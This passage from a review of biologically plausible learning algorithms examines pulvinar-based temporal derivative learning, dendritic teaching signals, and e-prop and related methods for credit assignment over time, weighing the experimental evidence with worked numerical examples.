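His proposal for how the brain produces the two phases centres on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. The pulvinar, one of its nuclei, receives two kinds of input from the visual cortex:

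- Many connections of ordinary strength come from layer 6 of higher areas. Together they produce a prediction on the pulvinar's neurons.
- A few very strong connections come from layer 5 of lower areas. These cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent. Each burst briefly replaces the prediction with a copy of the lower area's activity, which serves as the outcome.

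Neurons in the pulvinar show first the prediction and then the outcome, which comes from the senses and serves as the target. They send both back to the cortical areas that made the prediction, without subtracting one from the other. Any change in activity spreads through the two-way connections between areas, so every neuron has its own change.

A synapse could detect the change by keeping a fast and a slow running average of its recent activity. At the end of a cycle, the fast average mostly reflects the outcome, while the slow one still contains much of the prediction. Subtracting the slow average from the fast one therefore gives a positive value if activity rose and a negative value if it fell. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes that compete at synapses compute this difference. CaMKII promotes strengthening, DAPK1 promotes weakening, and calcium entering the cell activates both through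 the same protein. The scheme works if CaMKII responds faster overall, a condition that O'Reilly states without claiming that it holds.

A difference in speed between the two averages is not enough to make a synapse respond only to changes in activity. Suppose the averages have time constants of 50 and 200 milliseconds and start from zero after silence. After 200 milliseconds of steady activity, the fast average has reached 98% of its final value and the slow one only 63%, so the synapse would strengthen. Weighting the slow average 1.55 times as heavily cancels this effect, and a rise or fall in activity halfway through then produces equal and opposite changes. But with the same weighting, a steady burst of 100 milliseconds would strengthen the synapse and one of 400 would weaken it. A more elaborate chemical model might avoid this, but the simple version needs careful tuning.

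### Four firing patterns in hippocampal slices

Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested the prediction at synapses in area CA1 of the mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the incoming axons at 25 or 50 pulses per second while injecting a weaker or stronger current into the receiving neuron. Each pattern lasted 200 milliseconds, and the rate either changed halfway through or stayed constant. They repeated the pattern ten times with pauses of 400 milliseconds, then measured the neuron's response to test pulses 30 to 35 minutes later.

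| Pulses per second, first half then second half | Response relative to baseline (± standard error) | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50, then 25 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 throughout | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 throughout | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The rising pattern strengthened the synapses and the falling pattern weakened them, although both had the same total stimulation. Constant rates produced no significant change. A rule that depends only on total activity cannot explain this, because under such a rule the constant 50-pulse pattern, which had the most activity, should have caused the most strengthening.

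The effect of order is the best-supported part of the result, since the rising and falling patterns differed by 0.69, nearly four times the standard error of that difference. The evidence that constant rates cause no change is weaker. The rising pattern exceeded the constant 25-pulse pattern by 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.21, so the data don't clearly separate strengthening from no change. The small groups also make it hard to tell no change from an increase of around 10%.

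The experiment also doesn't isolate the rule that the theory needs. Activity on the sending and receiving sides always rose or fell together, so the results cannot distinguish a rule based on the difference between two products from one that follows only one side's change. The receiving cells often spiked less than intended, so the experimenters described that side by the injected current instead of a firing rate. Calcium-based rules that give late activity more weight than early activity might also produce an effect of order.

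Another limitation is that the slices came from mice 16 to 18 days old and sat in fluid with 2 millimolar calcium, so the earlier doubts about rules measured at unnaturally high calcium apply here too. The theory is about the neocortex, although its proponents think the same rule operates in CA1. CA1 neurons also undergo the plateau-driven plasticity described earlier, which Jang and colleagues regard as a second, faster kind of learning. The study is a preprint, and O'Reilly is one of its four authors, so an independent replication would add a lot to the evidence.

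### Is it the only sufficient theory?

O'Reilly argues that a sufficient theory of cortical learning must approximate a powerful algorithm known to scale, use known circuits, and explain the chemistry in detail. His conclusion, which he calls "deliberately provocative", is that only the temporal derivative model does all three.

On the first criterion, his evidence is the success of backpropagation itself, but that success doesn't automatically extend to approximations, as the one-sided nudging on CIFAR-10 showed. The pulvinar's strong inputs also look more like fixing an output at the outcome than like a gentle nudge. Kerjan and colleagues point out that even moving the output only part of the way to the target and holding it there, as O'Reilly proposed in 1996, does not generally follow the gradient of any loss. In the chain, a tiny movement of this kind gives updates of 0.4 and 0.1 instead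 of 2 and 0.5. The updates have the right direction but only a fifth of the right size, and that fraction depends on w₂. With several outputs the fractions can differ, which also changes the direction. In Kerjan and colleagues' tests, this method matched nudging on CIFAR-100 but did significantly worse on a shrunken version of ImageNet. O'Reilly's spiking simulations learn a range of cognitive tasks, which is evidence that the circuit can learn but not that it scales.

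The theory is strongest on the second criterion, because the two kinds of pulvinar input and the two-way cortical connections are well documented. But its derivation from backpropagation assumes that the two-way connections have matching strengths, and in real brains they match only loosely. Rival theories also use known anatomy, including those in which the two signals arrive on different branches of a neuron instead of at different times.

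The third criterion is not met. Jang and colleagues write that the molecular basis of their result "is yet to be determined", and nobody has confirmed the predicted difference in speed between the two enzymes at these synapses. O'Reilly himself calls for more experiments to decide between the proposed circuits and mechanisms, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only one of them is sufficient.

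## Teaching signals in the dendrites of cortical neurons

Two-phase algorithms separate the teaching signal from ordinary activity by sending them at different times. In another group of theories, the two signals arrive on different branches of the same neuron. Cortical pyramidal neurons receive sensory input mostly on their basal dendrites and feedback mostly on their apical dendrite. Around 2000, Konrad Körding and Peter König built learning models with two separate input sites, and several groups have since developed the idea into algorithms for networks with hidden layers.

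The idea relies on the far end of the apical dendrite being electrically distant from the soma, so that ordinary voltage changes there have little effect on the soma. But if enough input arrives there, calcium channels open and produce a plateau potential, which can make the neuron fire a burst of spikes. Feedback could therefore build up in the apical dendrite without much changing the neuron's response to sensory input, and still control how the neuron's synapses change. Plateau potentials drive behavioral timescale plasticity in the hippocampus.

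### Plateau potentials before and after the target

Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, see two problems with sending errors through separate neurons. Each hidden neuron would need its own partner neuron, and they knew of no evidence for such pairing in the neocortex. The partner would also have to signal negative errors by firing below its normal rate. As learning shrinks the errors, random variation in the partner's spiking would flip the sign of the error signal more often.

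In their model, each hidden neuron has a basal compartment, a soma and an apical compartment. The output neurons send spikes to the apical compartment through fixed random weights. In the main simulations the apical voltage has no effect on the soma, so activity flows only forward.

The network processes an image in two phases, each lasting roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds:

1. The image drives the network with no target. At the end, each hidden neuron averages its recent apical voltage and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The result is the first plateau, αᶠ.
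2. The image stays on while an external current forces the correct output neuron to its maximum rate and silences the others. Each hidden neuron then computes a second plateau, αᵗ.

Apart from a factor for the slope of the neuron's response, the basal weights change by

Δwᵢⱼ = η (αᵢᵗ − αᵢᶠ) xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activity of the sending neuron. In the two-weight chain, with a feedback weight of 2 and no nonlinearity, the apical voltage is 2 × 1 = 2 in the first phase and 2 × 2 = 4 in the second. The difference is 2, which is the update that backpropagation gives for w₁. With a random feedback weight of 0.5 the difference is only 0.5, so the model relies on feedback alignment.

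On MNIST, the test error was 8.3% with no hidden layer, 4.1% with one and 3.2% with two, so the hidden layers learned something useful. Further layers did not help, and the original feedback alignment network had done better with simpler neurons. A version in which the plateaus occurred at different times in different neurons learned about as well as the one in which they occurred together.

The model still has two phases, and each neuron has to store the first plateau until the second arrives. Guerguiev and colleagues speculate that chemical signals, such as those that regulate attention and arousal, could time the plateaus by briefly releasing the apical dendrites from inhibition.

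### Inhibitory neurons that cancel expected feedback

In 2018 João Sacramento and his colleagues removed the need to store a first plateau. They added inhibitory neurons that contact the apical dendrites and learn to predict the feedback from the activity of their own layer. If rₖ is the activity of neuron k in the layer above and qₘ is the activity of inhibitory neuron m, the apical voltage of neuron i is

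vᵢ = Σₖ bᵢₖ rₖ − Σₘ cᵢₘ qₘ

The inhibitory weights c adjust until this voltage is zero whenever the network runs without a target. When a target is present, any remaining voltage must come from feedback that the inhibition did not predict.

In the chain, an output of 1 and a feedback weight of 2 produce an excitation of 2, and the inhibition learns to subtract 2. Nudging the output to 1.1 raises the excitation to 2.2, which leaves a voltage of 0.2 until the nudge ends, when the voltage returns to 0. In the activity-difference scheme of Lillicrap and colleagues, an opposite change follows the nudge, but here there is none. A basal synapse can follow the voltage continuously, and the network needs no separate phases for learning. The feedback also doesn't have to reproduce the hidden unit's activity, because the inhibition cancels whatever feedback normally arrives.

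The apical voltage affects the soma slightly, and each basal synapse changes according to the difference between the neuron's firing and the firing that its basal input alone would cause. A simulated network learned to classify handwritten digits in this way. The network's success depends on accurate inhibition. Each inhibitory neuron also receives a signal from a matching neuron in the layer above, which brings back some of the pairing that Guerguiev and colleagues wanted to avoid. If the network makes the same error for a long time, the inhibition might also learn to cancel the teaching signal.

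### Bursts as the teaching signal

A hidden neuron also has to pass its teaching signal to the layer below, but it has only one axon. In 2021 Alexandre Payeur and his colleagues proposed that the axon carries two messages at once. They count a single spike or a whole burst as one event. Basal input sets the rate of events, which carries the sensory message, and apical input sets the fraction of events that are bursts, which carries the teaching signal.

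The learning rule compares this fraction, the burst probability, with its own recent average P̄. For each event in the receiving neuron, a recently active synapse changes by

Δw = η (1 − P̄) xⱼ  if the event is a burst

Δw = −η P̄ xⱼ  if it is a single spike

where xⱼ is a trace of the sending neuron's recent events. Suppose that P̄ is 0.2 and the neuron produces ten events. With two bursts, the changes add up to 2 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = 0, in units of ηxⱼ. With four bursts they add up to +2, and with one burst to −1. More bursting than usual strengthens the synapse and less weakens it, so the signal can have either sign.

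Synapses can separate the two messages again. Some synapses weaken briefly with each spike, so they respond about equally to a burst and a single spike. Others strengthen briefly, so they respond mainly to bursts. If the first kind carries signals upward and the second carries them downward, each direction carries its own message. Payeur and colleagues combined the rule with learned feedback connections and reported that simplified networks that did not model individual spikes could learn to classify photographs.

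The burst code is noisy. At a burst probability of 0.2, the number of bursts in ten events typically varies by about 1.3 by chance, which is more than the single extra burst expected if the probability rises to 0.3. A neuron would need many events to transmit a small error, or a group of similar neurons would have to transmit it together. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) add in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* that burst models rely heavily on a clean division between the two kinds of synapse, whereas measured synapses vary more and filter less sharply. They also note that nobody has shown that these models work when every neuron must be either excitatory or inhibitory.

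### Dendritic target propagation

Galloni and colleagues' own model (*Cell Reports*, 2026) satisfies that restriction. Each of its two hidden layers has 500 excitatory neurons, 50 inhibitory neurons that contact the excitatory neurons' somas, and 50 that contact their apical dendrites. As in Sacramento's circuit, the dendritic inhibition learns to cancel feedback. When a target then nudges the output neurons, the feedback that is not cancelled changes the apical state dᵢ of each hidden neuron.

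This state has two effects. It raises or lowers the neuron's firing, which passes the signal to the layer below, and it sets the change in the forward weights:

Δwᵢⱼ = η dᵢ xⱼ  if neuron i is active, and 0 otherwise

The method is a form of target propagation because each neuron's activity moves towards a target. But the feedback weights initially copy the forward weights, so the signal approximates the gradient instead of an inverse.

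The researchers trained the network on MNIST, one image at a time, and varied parts of the circuit to see which were necessary. The incoming weights of the inhibitory neurons that contact somas could stay random without harming performance. When the incoming weights of the neurons that contact dendrites were random, the feedback was poorly cancelled and classification suffered. A Hebbian rule with a fixed total weight per neuron fixed both problems, although it uses no teaching signal. This leads to a testable prediction that dendrite-targeting inhibitory neurons should change their tuning during learning. Galloni and colleagues also point out that nobody has directly tested whether dendritic voltage or calcium spikes alter the strength of inhibitory synapses on the dendrites.

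They then kept the circuit and changed the rule for the forward weights. A contrastive Hebbian rule and a version of behavioral timescale plasticity did about as well as the rule above. BCM did worse, and its weight changes were nearly at right angles to the gradient. The behavioral timescale rule still worked, though it sometimes changed weights in the opposite direction to backpropagation. But experiments have not established what happens when a dendrite is less active than at rest, and the model uses the simpler rule in that case.

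Using copies of the forward weights for feedback is weight transport, so the researchers also tried separate feedback weights. The forward and feedback weights started only about 45° apart because they were all positive. When the feedback weights were fixed, the angle grew during training, whereas it shrinks in feedback alignment. Letting the feedback weights learn from the change in the upper neuron's firing improved the match.

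The method has been shown to work only on small tasks. Its accuracy was comparable to backpropagation's on a task with points arranged in spirals on a plane. The only image task was MNIST. The researchers searched 30,000 combinations of settings for each network, so the results show that the circuit can work but not that it is robust. Signals flow in both directions throughout, but each image is still presented first without a target and then with one. The dendritic inhibition learns only from the first period, and the model holds the dendritic states constant during the second, so a brain would need some way to mark the change between them.

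Models with more detailed dendrites have not matched backpropagation either. In *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape* (2026), a local rule for neurons with branched dendrites scored 5 to 6 percentage points below backpropagation on MNIST and two similar image sets. The paper identifies the accuracy of the feedback as a major bottleneck.

### An experiment with a known loss

All these models predict that the apical dendrites of different neurons receive different teaching signals. This is hard to test in an ordinary task, because nobody knows whether a particular neuron should become more or less active for the animal to improve. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by choosing how each neuron affected the task. *Nature* published the study in February 2026,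 but the numbers below come from the January 2025 preprint.

Six mice, with their heads held still under a microscope, watched a striped pattern on a screen. A computer set the pattern's angle using the difference in average activity between two groups of four or five layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain. Activity in the P+ group turned the pattern towards a target angle of 90°, and activity in the P− group turned it away. A mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn a drop of sugar water. The researchers chose neurons with clear signals and assigned them to the groups at random, and the two groups were intermingled in the tissue.

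The experimenters set the difficulty so that the activity recorded before each session would have succeeded about half the time. Accuracy averaged 63% over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. The P+ neurons kept roughly their original activity, while the P− neurons became less active.

The researchers used a fluorescent protein to measure calcium at two points on each neuron's main apical branch, one near the soma and one just below where the branch divides into its upper tuft. Calcium rose at both points together in the vast majority of events, so the timing of events gave little information about the dendrite alone. The relative size of the two signals was more informative, because experiments in brain slices had shown that current injected into the upper part of the branch produces a larger dendritic signal than current injected at the soma, even with the same number of spikes.

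For each neuron, a straight line was fitted to the size of the dendritic signal plotted against the size of the somatic signal. The residual is the distance of an event from that line. If the line predicts a dendritic signal of 1.0 and the measured signal is 1.3, the residual is +0.3 and the dendritic signal was amplified. A negative residual means that it was attenuated. The fit makes the residuals uncorrelated with the size of the somatic signal. Anaesthesia, which reduces feedback from higher areas, lowered the residuals, as expected if they reflect apical input.

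### Opposite signals in the two groups

The residuals contained information about the task. A simple classifier trained on the residuals of all the neurons in view distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy in the two seconds after the outcome, compared with 52% for shuffled data. In the two seconds before the outcome, it predicted success or failure with 57% accuracy, compared with 49% for shuffled data. In another test, the activity of surrounding neurons predicted with 61% accuracy whether an event would be amplified, but only in the roughly one fifth of neurons where the classifier's confidence tracked the size of the residual. These effects are modest, but they show that the dendrites carried information that the size of the somatic signal did not.

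The more important test compared the groups. The researchers divided the task into two-second windows in which the error, meaning the distance from the target, was either falling or rising. A scalar signal would move the dendrites of both groups in the same direction. Instead they moved in opposite directions:

| Group | Mean residual while error fell | Mean residual while error rose |
|---|---|---|
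| P+ | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| P− | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The groups differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations in each kind of window. The statistical tests used between 240 and 292 data points per group, but six mice with at most five neurons per group provide at most 30 neurons. The same neurons must therefore have been counted on several days, so the very small reported p-values probably overstate the certainty. The pattern appeared in all six mice, which is better evidence for the result. If either direction were equally likely in each mouse, this would happen once in 64 times.

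The pattern remained when the researchers analyzed only neurons whose somatic activity was the same in both kinds of window. This makes it less likely that the dendrites simply followed the soma, which could otherwise explain the pattern because P+ activity itself makes the error fall.

### Switching the signal off

In a second set of mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons in layer 1, the outermost layer of the cortex, where they contact the apical dendrites. This eliminated the difference between the groups, and the classifiers' accuracy fell to chance. The mice also failed to learn. Their accuracy was 51% in the early sessions and 56% in the later ones, neither clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

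However, the inhibition also cut the rate of calcium events at the soma by about four fifths. The researchers reset the target to match the lower activity, so the task was still achievable. But Hebbian synapses change little when neurons rarely fire, and this alone could slow learning. The low activity could also have weakened the classifiers, since the analysis gave a value of zero to every neuron with no event in the window. The experiment shows that learning needs normal activity in this circuit, but it is weaker evidence that learning needs the neuron-specific part of the dendritic signal.

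### What the dendritic signal might be

The signal also differs from the one backpropagation would send, because it tracked the change in the error rather than its size. Suppose the pattern is at 30° and turning towards the target, and later at 60° and turning away. Backpropagation would signal an increase in P+ activity both times, and a larger one at 30°, where the error is greater. The residuals of P+ neurons instead rose when the error was falling and fell when it was rising.

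This makes the signal harder to interpret as an instruction. If amplification strengthens a neuron's inputs, as in most of the models, then a rising error would strengthen P− neurons and weaken P+ neurons, the opposite of what is needed. The right changes would have to come from periods of falling error, or from synapses that respond to the signal in some other way. The experiment measured activity, not synaptic strength, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

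Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the dendritic activity may serve moment-to-moment computation instead of, or as well as, teaching. For example, neurons that are active together might share feedback that amplifies their dendrites. In support of this idea, the opposite patterns also appeared in neurons that had no effect on the display but whose activity was correlated with that of P+ or P− neurons. A teaching signal based strictly on each neuron's effect would have excluded these neurons. But a real brain might be unable to exclude them, since no mechanism that learns from the outcome can tell correlated neurons apart.

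The source of the signal is also unknown. It could be higher cortical areas, dopamine or a similar chemical, or local circuits, and Francioni and colleagues do not know whether each area computes its own errors or receives them from others. They consider the results compatible with both difference target propagation and relatives of backpropagation. Mark Harnett, who led the work, told MIT that it is the first biological evidence of neuron-specific instructive learning in the cortex. There is good evidence that the signals are neuron-specific, but still only indirect evidence that they instruct learning.

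The task was also simpler than the problem the models address. The computer connected eight or ten neurons in one area directly to the display, so they acted as output units. The experiment did not test whether a useful signal also reaches neurons in the position of hidden units.

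## Credit over time, spiking networks and neuromorphic hardware

Most of the algorithms described so far learn from still images and receive the correct answer while the image is present. Animals receive changing input and often discover the result of an action long after taking it. Even looking at a picture takes time, because the eyes keep moving, as *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* (2019) points out. A synapse may therefore need to change because of activity that ended seconds earlier.

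In a rodent task that shows the difficulty, the animal runs along a virtual corridor, sees several cues on its left and right, and must turn at the end towards the side that had more. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, simulated a version in which each trial lasts 2,250 milliseconds. All the cues appear in the first 1,050 milliseconds, but the network receives an error signal only in the last 150, more than a second after the cues have gone.

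### Backpropagation through time

Engineers usually handle such tasks with recurrent networks, whose neurons connect in loops, so that activity at one moment depends on earlier activity. The standard training method, backpropagation through time, treats each time step as a layer, so a network that runs for 100 steps becomes a feedforward network of 100 layers, each a copy of the original with the same weights. Ordinary backpropagation then runs from the last layer to the first, and each weight changes by the sum of the changes computed for its copies.

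Take two neurons, p and q, that each keep half of their activity from one step to the next. Neuron p receives the input x through weight w, and q receives p's activity one step later through weight v. The output y is the sum of the two:

p(t) = 0.5 p(t−1) + w x(t)

q(t) = 0.5 q(t−1) + v p(t−1)

y(t) = p(t) + q(t)

Let both weights be 1, the input be 1 at step 1 and 0 afterwards, and the loss depend only on the output at step 3. Over the three steps, the activity of p is then 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the activity of q is 0, 1 and 1, so the final output is 1.25.

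The backward pass starts at step 3, where an extra unit of activity in either neuron raises the output by 1. At step 2, an extra unit in q raises the output by 0.5, because half of it remains at the next step. An extra unit in p raises it by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, because half remains in p and all of it also reaches q. At step 1, an extra unit in p raises the output by 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.25. The slope of the loss with respect to w is therefore 1.25 times the output error. Loops between the neurons would add terms but not change the method.

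The procedure has to store every neuron's activity at every step and then go through it in reverse. With one-millisecond steps, the corridor task requires 2,250 stored values per neuron. No weight can change until the trial is over. Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain*, note that a physical network would need a lot of extra circuitry to store this history, recall it and play it backward.

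Long sequences also make the gradient unstable. If each step back multiplies the error by 0.9, only about 0.003% remains after 100 steps, and if each step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold. Ororbia therefore lists the difficulty of linking distant events as a practical problem with backpropagation as well as a biological one. Engineers can cut the history into short windows, but then the algorithm cannot learn links longer than a window.

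### Real-time recurrent learning

Real-time recurrent learning, which Ronald Williams and David Zipser developed in the 1980s, computes the same gradient forward in time. It keeps a running record of how much each neuron's current activity would change if each weight were slightly different. In the example, the sensitivity of p to w is 1, 0.5 and 0.25 over the three steps, and the sensitivity of q to w is 0, 1 and 1. When the error arrives at step 3, the two current values add up to 1.25, as before. The network needs no stored history and can learn at every step.

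Keeping this record takes far more computation than running the network. A fully connected network of n neurons has n² weights, so the record holds n³ sensitivities. Updating each one requires a sum over all n neurons, so each time step takes about n⁴ operations. For 1,000 neurons that is a trillion operations, compared with about a million to run the network. The record is also not local. The synapse that holds w contacts p, but its update depends on how w affected q and, in a larger network, every other neuron.

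### The factorization behind e-prop

E-prop, the algorithm that Bellec and colleagues propose, keeps only the part of this record that a single synapse could hold. Let hᵢ(t) be the internal state of neuron i, such as its voltage, and aᵢ(t) the activity that it sends to other neurons. The usual form of the gradient adds up the effects of the weight at every step s:

dL/dwᵢⱼ = Σₛ [dL/dhᵢ(s)] [∂hᵢ(s)/∂wᵢⱼ]

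The internal state at step s can affect the loss L in two ways. It determines the activity that the neuron sends out at that step, and it influences the neuron's own state at the next one:

dL/dhᵢ(s) = λᵢ(s) [∂aᵢ(s)/∂hᵢ(s)] + [dL/dhᵢ(s+1)] [∂hᵢ(s+1)/∂hᵢ(s)]

Here λᵢ(s) is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's activity, which Bellec and colleagues call the learning signal. Substituting the second equation into itself for all later steps, and the result into the first, gives a long sum. Each term contains one learning signal, multiplied by factors that involve only neuron i and the synapse from j. Grouping the terms by the time of the learning signal gives

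dL/dwᵢⱼ = Σₜ λᵢ(t) eᵢⱼ(t)

where eᵢⱼ is an eligibility trace, as in three-factor rules. The synapse can compute it as time passes:

εᵢⱼ(t) = [∂hᵢ(t)/∂hᵢ(t−1)] εᵢⱼ(t−1) + ∂hᵢ(t)/∂wᵢⱼ

eᵢⱼ(t) = [∂aᵢ(t)/∂hᵢ(t)] εᵢⱼ(t)

Up to this point the calculation is exact. The trace runs forward and uses only local quantities, so the whole difficulty is now in the learning signal. The exact signal includes the effects that a neuron's present activity will have later through other neurons, and nobody can know these in advance. E-prop drops them and keeps the direct effect on the current output error:

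λᵢ(t) ≈ Σₖ Bᵢₖ (yₖ(t) − yₖ*(t))

where yₖ* is the target for output k and Bᵢₖ is a feedback weight. The feedback weights can copy the output weights, which is weight transport again. They can also stay random, as in direct feedback alignment, or start random and learn by a rule that mirrors the one for the output weights.

The two-neuron example shows how much this can lose. The learning signals below are for neuron p, in units of the output error.

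| Step | Trace of w | Exact learning signal | Signal that e-prop uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each trace by the exact signal and summing the products gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, the true slope. E-prop gives 0.25 because it leaves out the route through q. If v were −1 instead of 1, the true slope would be −0.75 but e-prop would still give 0.25, so it would change w in the wrong direction.

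### How well local traces work

The approximation does better when the relevant information stays inside the receiving neuron. Many cortical neurons adapt, so each spike makes the next one harder to trigger for a while. Bellec and colleagues cite estimates that about 20% of neurons in the mouse visual cortex and 40% in the human frontal lobe do this. They gave some of their model neurons a threshold that rises with every spike and recovers with a time constant of about 0.2 to 2 seconds. A trace that depends on this threshold can last as long. With a time constant of two seconds, 59% of the trace remains after the 1,050-millisecond gap in the corridor task, whereas a trace tied to a voltage that decays in 20 milliseconds would have vanished.

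With adapting neurons, all three versions of e-prop learned the corridor task, though they took somewhat longer than backpropagation through time. Without adapting neurons, even backpropagation through time failed. The slow threshold therefore provided much of the memory, and e-prop could use it because it is in the same cell as the synapse. With extra feedforward layers between the recurrent network and its outputs, backpropagation through time still learned the task, but e-prop with copied output weights did not.

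E-prop also came close to backpropagation through time at recognizing speech sounds in recordings of 630 speakers. Bellec and colleagues adapted it to learn from rewards by multiplying the learning signal by the trace, smoothing the product over time, and then multiplying it by the reward prediction error. Every neuron receives the same reward error, but the learning signal makes each neuron's update different. The resulting network reached a competitive score in the Atari game Pong. In Fishing Derby, which depends more on memory, it matched networks trained offline. It did so as a single player that saw only the current frame, without replaying stored games, although gradually lengthening the episodes helped to stabilize training.

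Murray (2019), in *Local online learning in recurrent networks with random feedback*, derived a similar rule from real-time recurrent learning by dropping the term that involves other neurons and replacing the feedback weights with fixed random ones. In his rule the trace fades at the same rate as the neuron's own activity. With a network of 30 units, the rule matched backpropagation through time at producing short rhythms but fell behind as the rhythms became longer. In a task that required reproducing the interval between two pulses, it performed similarly to backpropagation through time for intervals up to 15 times the neurons' time constant and worse beyond that.

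Murray then made his two approximations separately. Random feedback alone barely reduced performance, while dropping the nonlocal term caused essentially all of the gap. This suggests that, in such small networks, avoiding weight transport does less harm than losing the credit that passes through other neurons. When he froze the output weights, however, the recurrent weights learned nothing useful, because the output weights could no longer align with the feedback. For long sequences, Murray trains the network on short pieces and adds a circuit that strings them together, so the learning rule does not need to assign credit over long delays.

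### Neurons that anticipate

In a theory published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Ellenberger and colleagues pass the error down through the layers, as backpropagation does, and correct its timing on the way. E-prop instead sends the error straight from the outputs to each neuron.

The timing needs correction because neurons are slow. A simple model neuron with voltage u and input I obeys

τ du/dt = −u + I

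so its voltage lags behind its input. Rearranging the equation gives u + τ du/dt = I. A neuron that responded to its voltage plus τ times the voltage's rate of change would therefore pass on its input without any lag. Ellenberger and colleagues call this prospective coding and cite physiological evidence for it. Neurons that adapt respond more strongly to a rising input than to a steady one, for example, and bursting neurons are sensitive to the slope of their input.

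Each neuron in the theory has one time constant for its lag, τᵐ, and another for its anticipation, τʳ. If they are equal, the neuron responds without delay. If τᵐ is larger, its output reflects earlier input, and a mixture of such neurons gives the next layer information about input from several past moments.

The errors need the opposite treatment. A slow neuron's present activity affects the output over the following moments, so its exact error is a weighted average of future errors. Backpropagation through time computes this average by working backward after those errors have occurred. Ellenberger and colleagues instead use separate error neurons with the two time constants swapped, so that each error neuron extrapolates from the present error and its rate of change. For any regular oscillation, this shifts the error in time by exactly the right amount.

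The size of the error is less accurate. For a neuron with no anticipation of its own, the extrapolated error is 1 + (ωτᵐ)² times the exact one, where ω is the angular frequency of the signal. It is 1% too large when ωτᵐ is 0.1, twice the exact size at 1 and ten times the exact size at 3. The sign remains correct, and Ellenberger and colleagues expect fast oscillations in the error to average out during learning.

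As in predictive coding, the neural activity and a local learning rule both follow from an energy made of squared mismatches. The proposed circuit, like that of Max and colleagues, puts error neurons in layer 2/3 of the cortex and ordinary neurons in deeper layers, with errors reaching the apical dendrites. Learning runs continuously, without separate phases. The circuit assumes a separate population of error neurons, and researchers dispute whether the cortex has one.

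### Tests on sequences

The researchers tested the method on MNIST-1D, a set of noisy sequences in ten classes. Only a quarter of each sequence contains useful information, at a random position. Their network received one value at a time and updated its weights throughout, including while receiving only noise. They also tested the method on one-second recordings of spoken commands. They trained the comparison networks offline with variants of backpropagation.

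| Network | MNIST-1D accuracy | Spoken command accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective neurons, trained online | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Feedforward network that sees the whole sequence at once | 65.5% | 88.0% |
| Convolutional network over time | 96.7% | 92.3% |
| Recurrent network with gated memory (GRU) | 94.0% | 94.9% |

These are strong results for a local rule that doesn't revisit earlier time steps, since the comparison networks had easier conditions. The tasks are still small, and the larger network for MNIST-1D had only 42,000 adjustable parameters. The method also tolerated imperfect feedback weights, and performance hardly changed as long as the angle between the feedback and forward weights stayed below 30°.

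Several limitations make the theory harder to apply to a brain. Each error neuron should have the time constants of its partner in reverse, and this match must hold as the network learns. In the largest simulations, the researchers reduced the influence of errors on ordinary activity almost to zero because the networks had become sensitive to it. The model uses firing rates instead of spikes. All the sequence classifiers were layered networks without connections between neurons in the same layer, so the approximation is untested in circuits with dense loops, where backpropagation through time seems most necessary.

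A more basic limit of extrapolation is that it works only when the present error contains a hint of the next one, as it does for a smooth signal. In the corridor task the error is zero until the end of the trial, so its rate of change can't be used to predict what is coming. An eligibility trace avoids this problem because it persists until the error arrives. The two methods therefore seem complementary, since extrapolation could correct short delays between layers and traces could cover longer gaps within a neuron. In EBRAINS's *From brains to AI*, Paul Haider says that cortical networks "could approximate BPTT in real time" (BPTT is backpropagation through time). That is reasonable for the short delays, but the tests don't establish it for the longer gaps.

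### Spikes and surrogate gradients

Bellec and colleagues' networks communicate by spikes, which cause a separate mathematical problem. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In steps of one millisecond, its voltage v changes by

vᵢ(t+1) = α vᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ(t) − aᵢ(t) θ

where θ is the firing threshold and a is 1 when a neuron spikes and 0 otherwise. The last term lowers the voltage after a spike. With a voltage that decays over 20 milliseconds, α is about 0.95.

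If the threshold is 1, a steady input of 0.040 per step raises the voltage to 0.82 and holds it there, so the neuron never fires. An input of 0.041 also produces no spikes. With an input of 0.060, the neuron first fires after 34 milliseconds. A small change in a weight therefore usually doesn't affect whether a neuron spikes at a given moment, but occasionally it switches the output between 0 and 1. The slope of the spike with respect to the voltage is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope at every neuron, so the error becomes either zero or undefined.

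A surrogate gradient replaces the slope with a smooth function during learning, while the neuron continues to send real spikes. Bellec and colleagues use

ψ = (0.3/θ) max(0, 1 − |v − θ|/θ)

which is greatest at the threshold and falls to zero when the voltage is at 0 or at twice the threshold. The neuron that never fired, with its voltage at 0.82, now has a slope of about 0.25. Learning can change its weights even though it has not produced a spike. Other researchers choose other shapes. *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* uses a combination of bell curves that dips slightly below zero away from its peak. Since the real slope is unusable, no shape is the correct one, and the "exact" factorization in e-prop is exact only relative to the surrogate.

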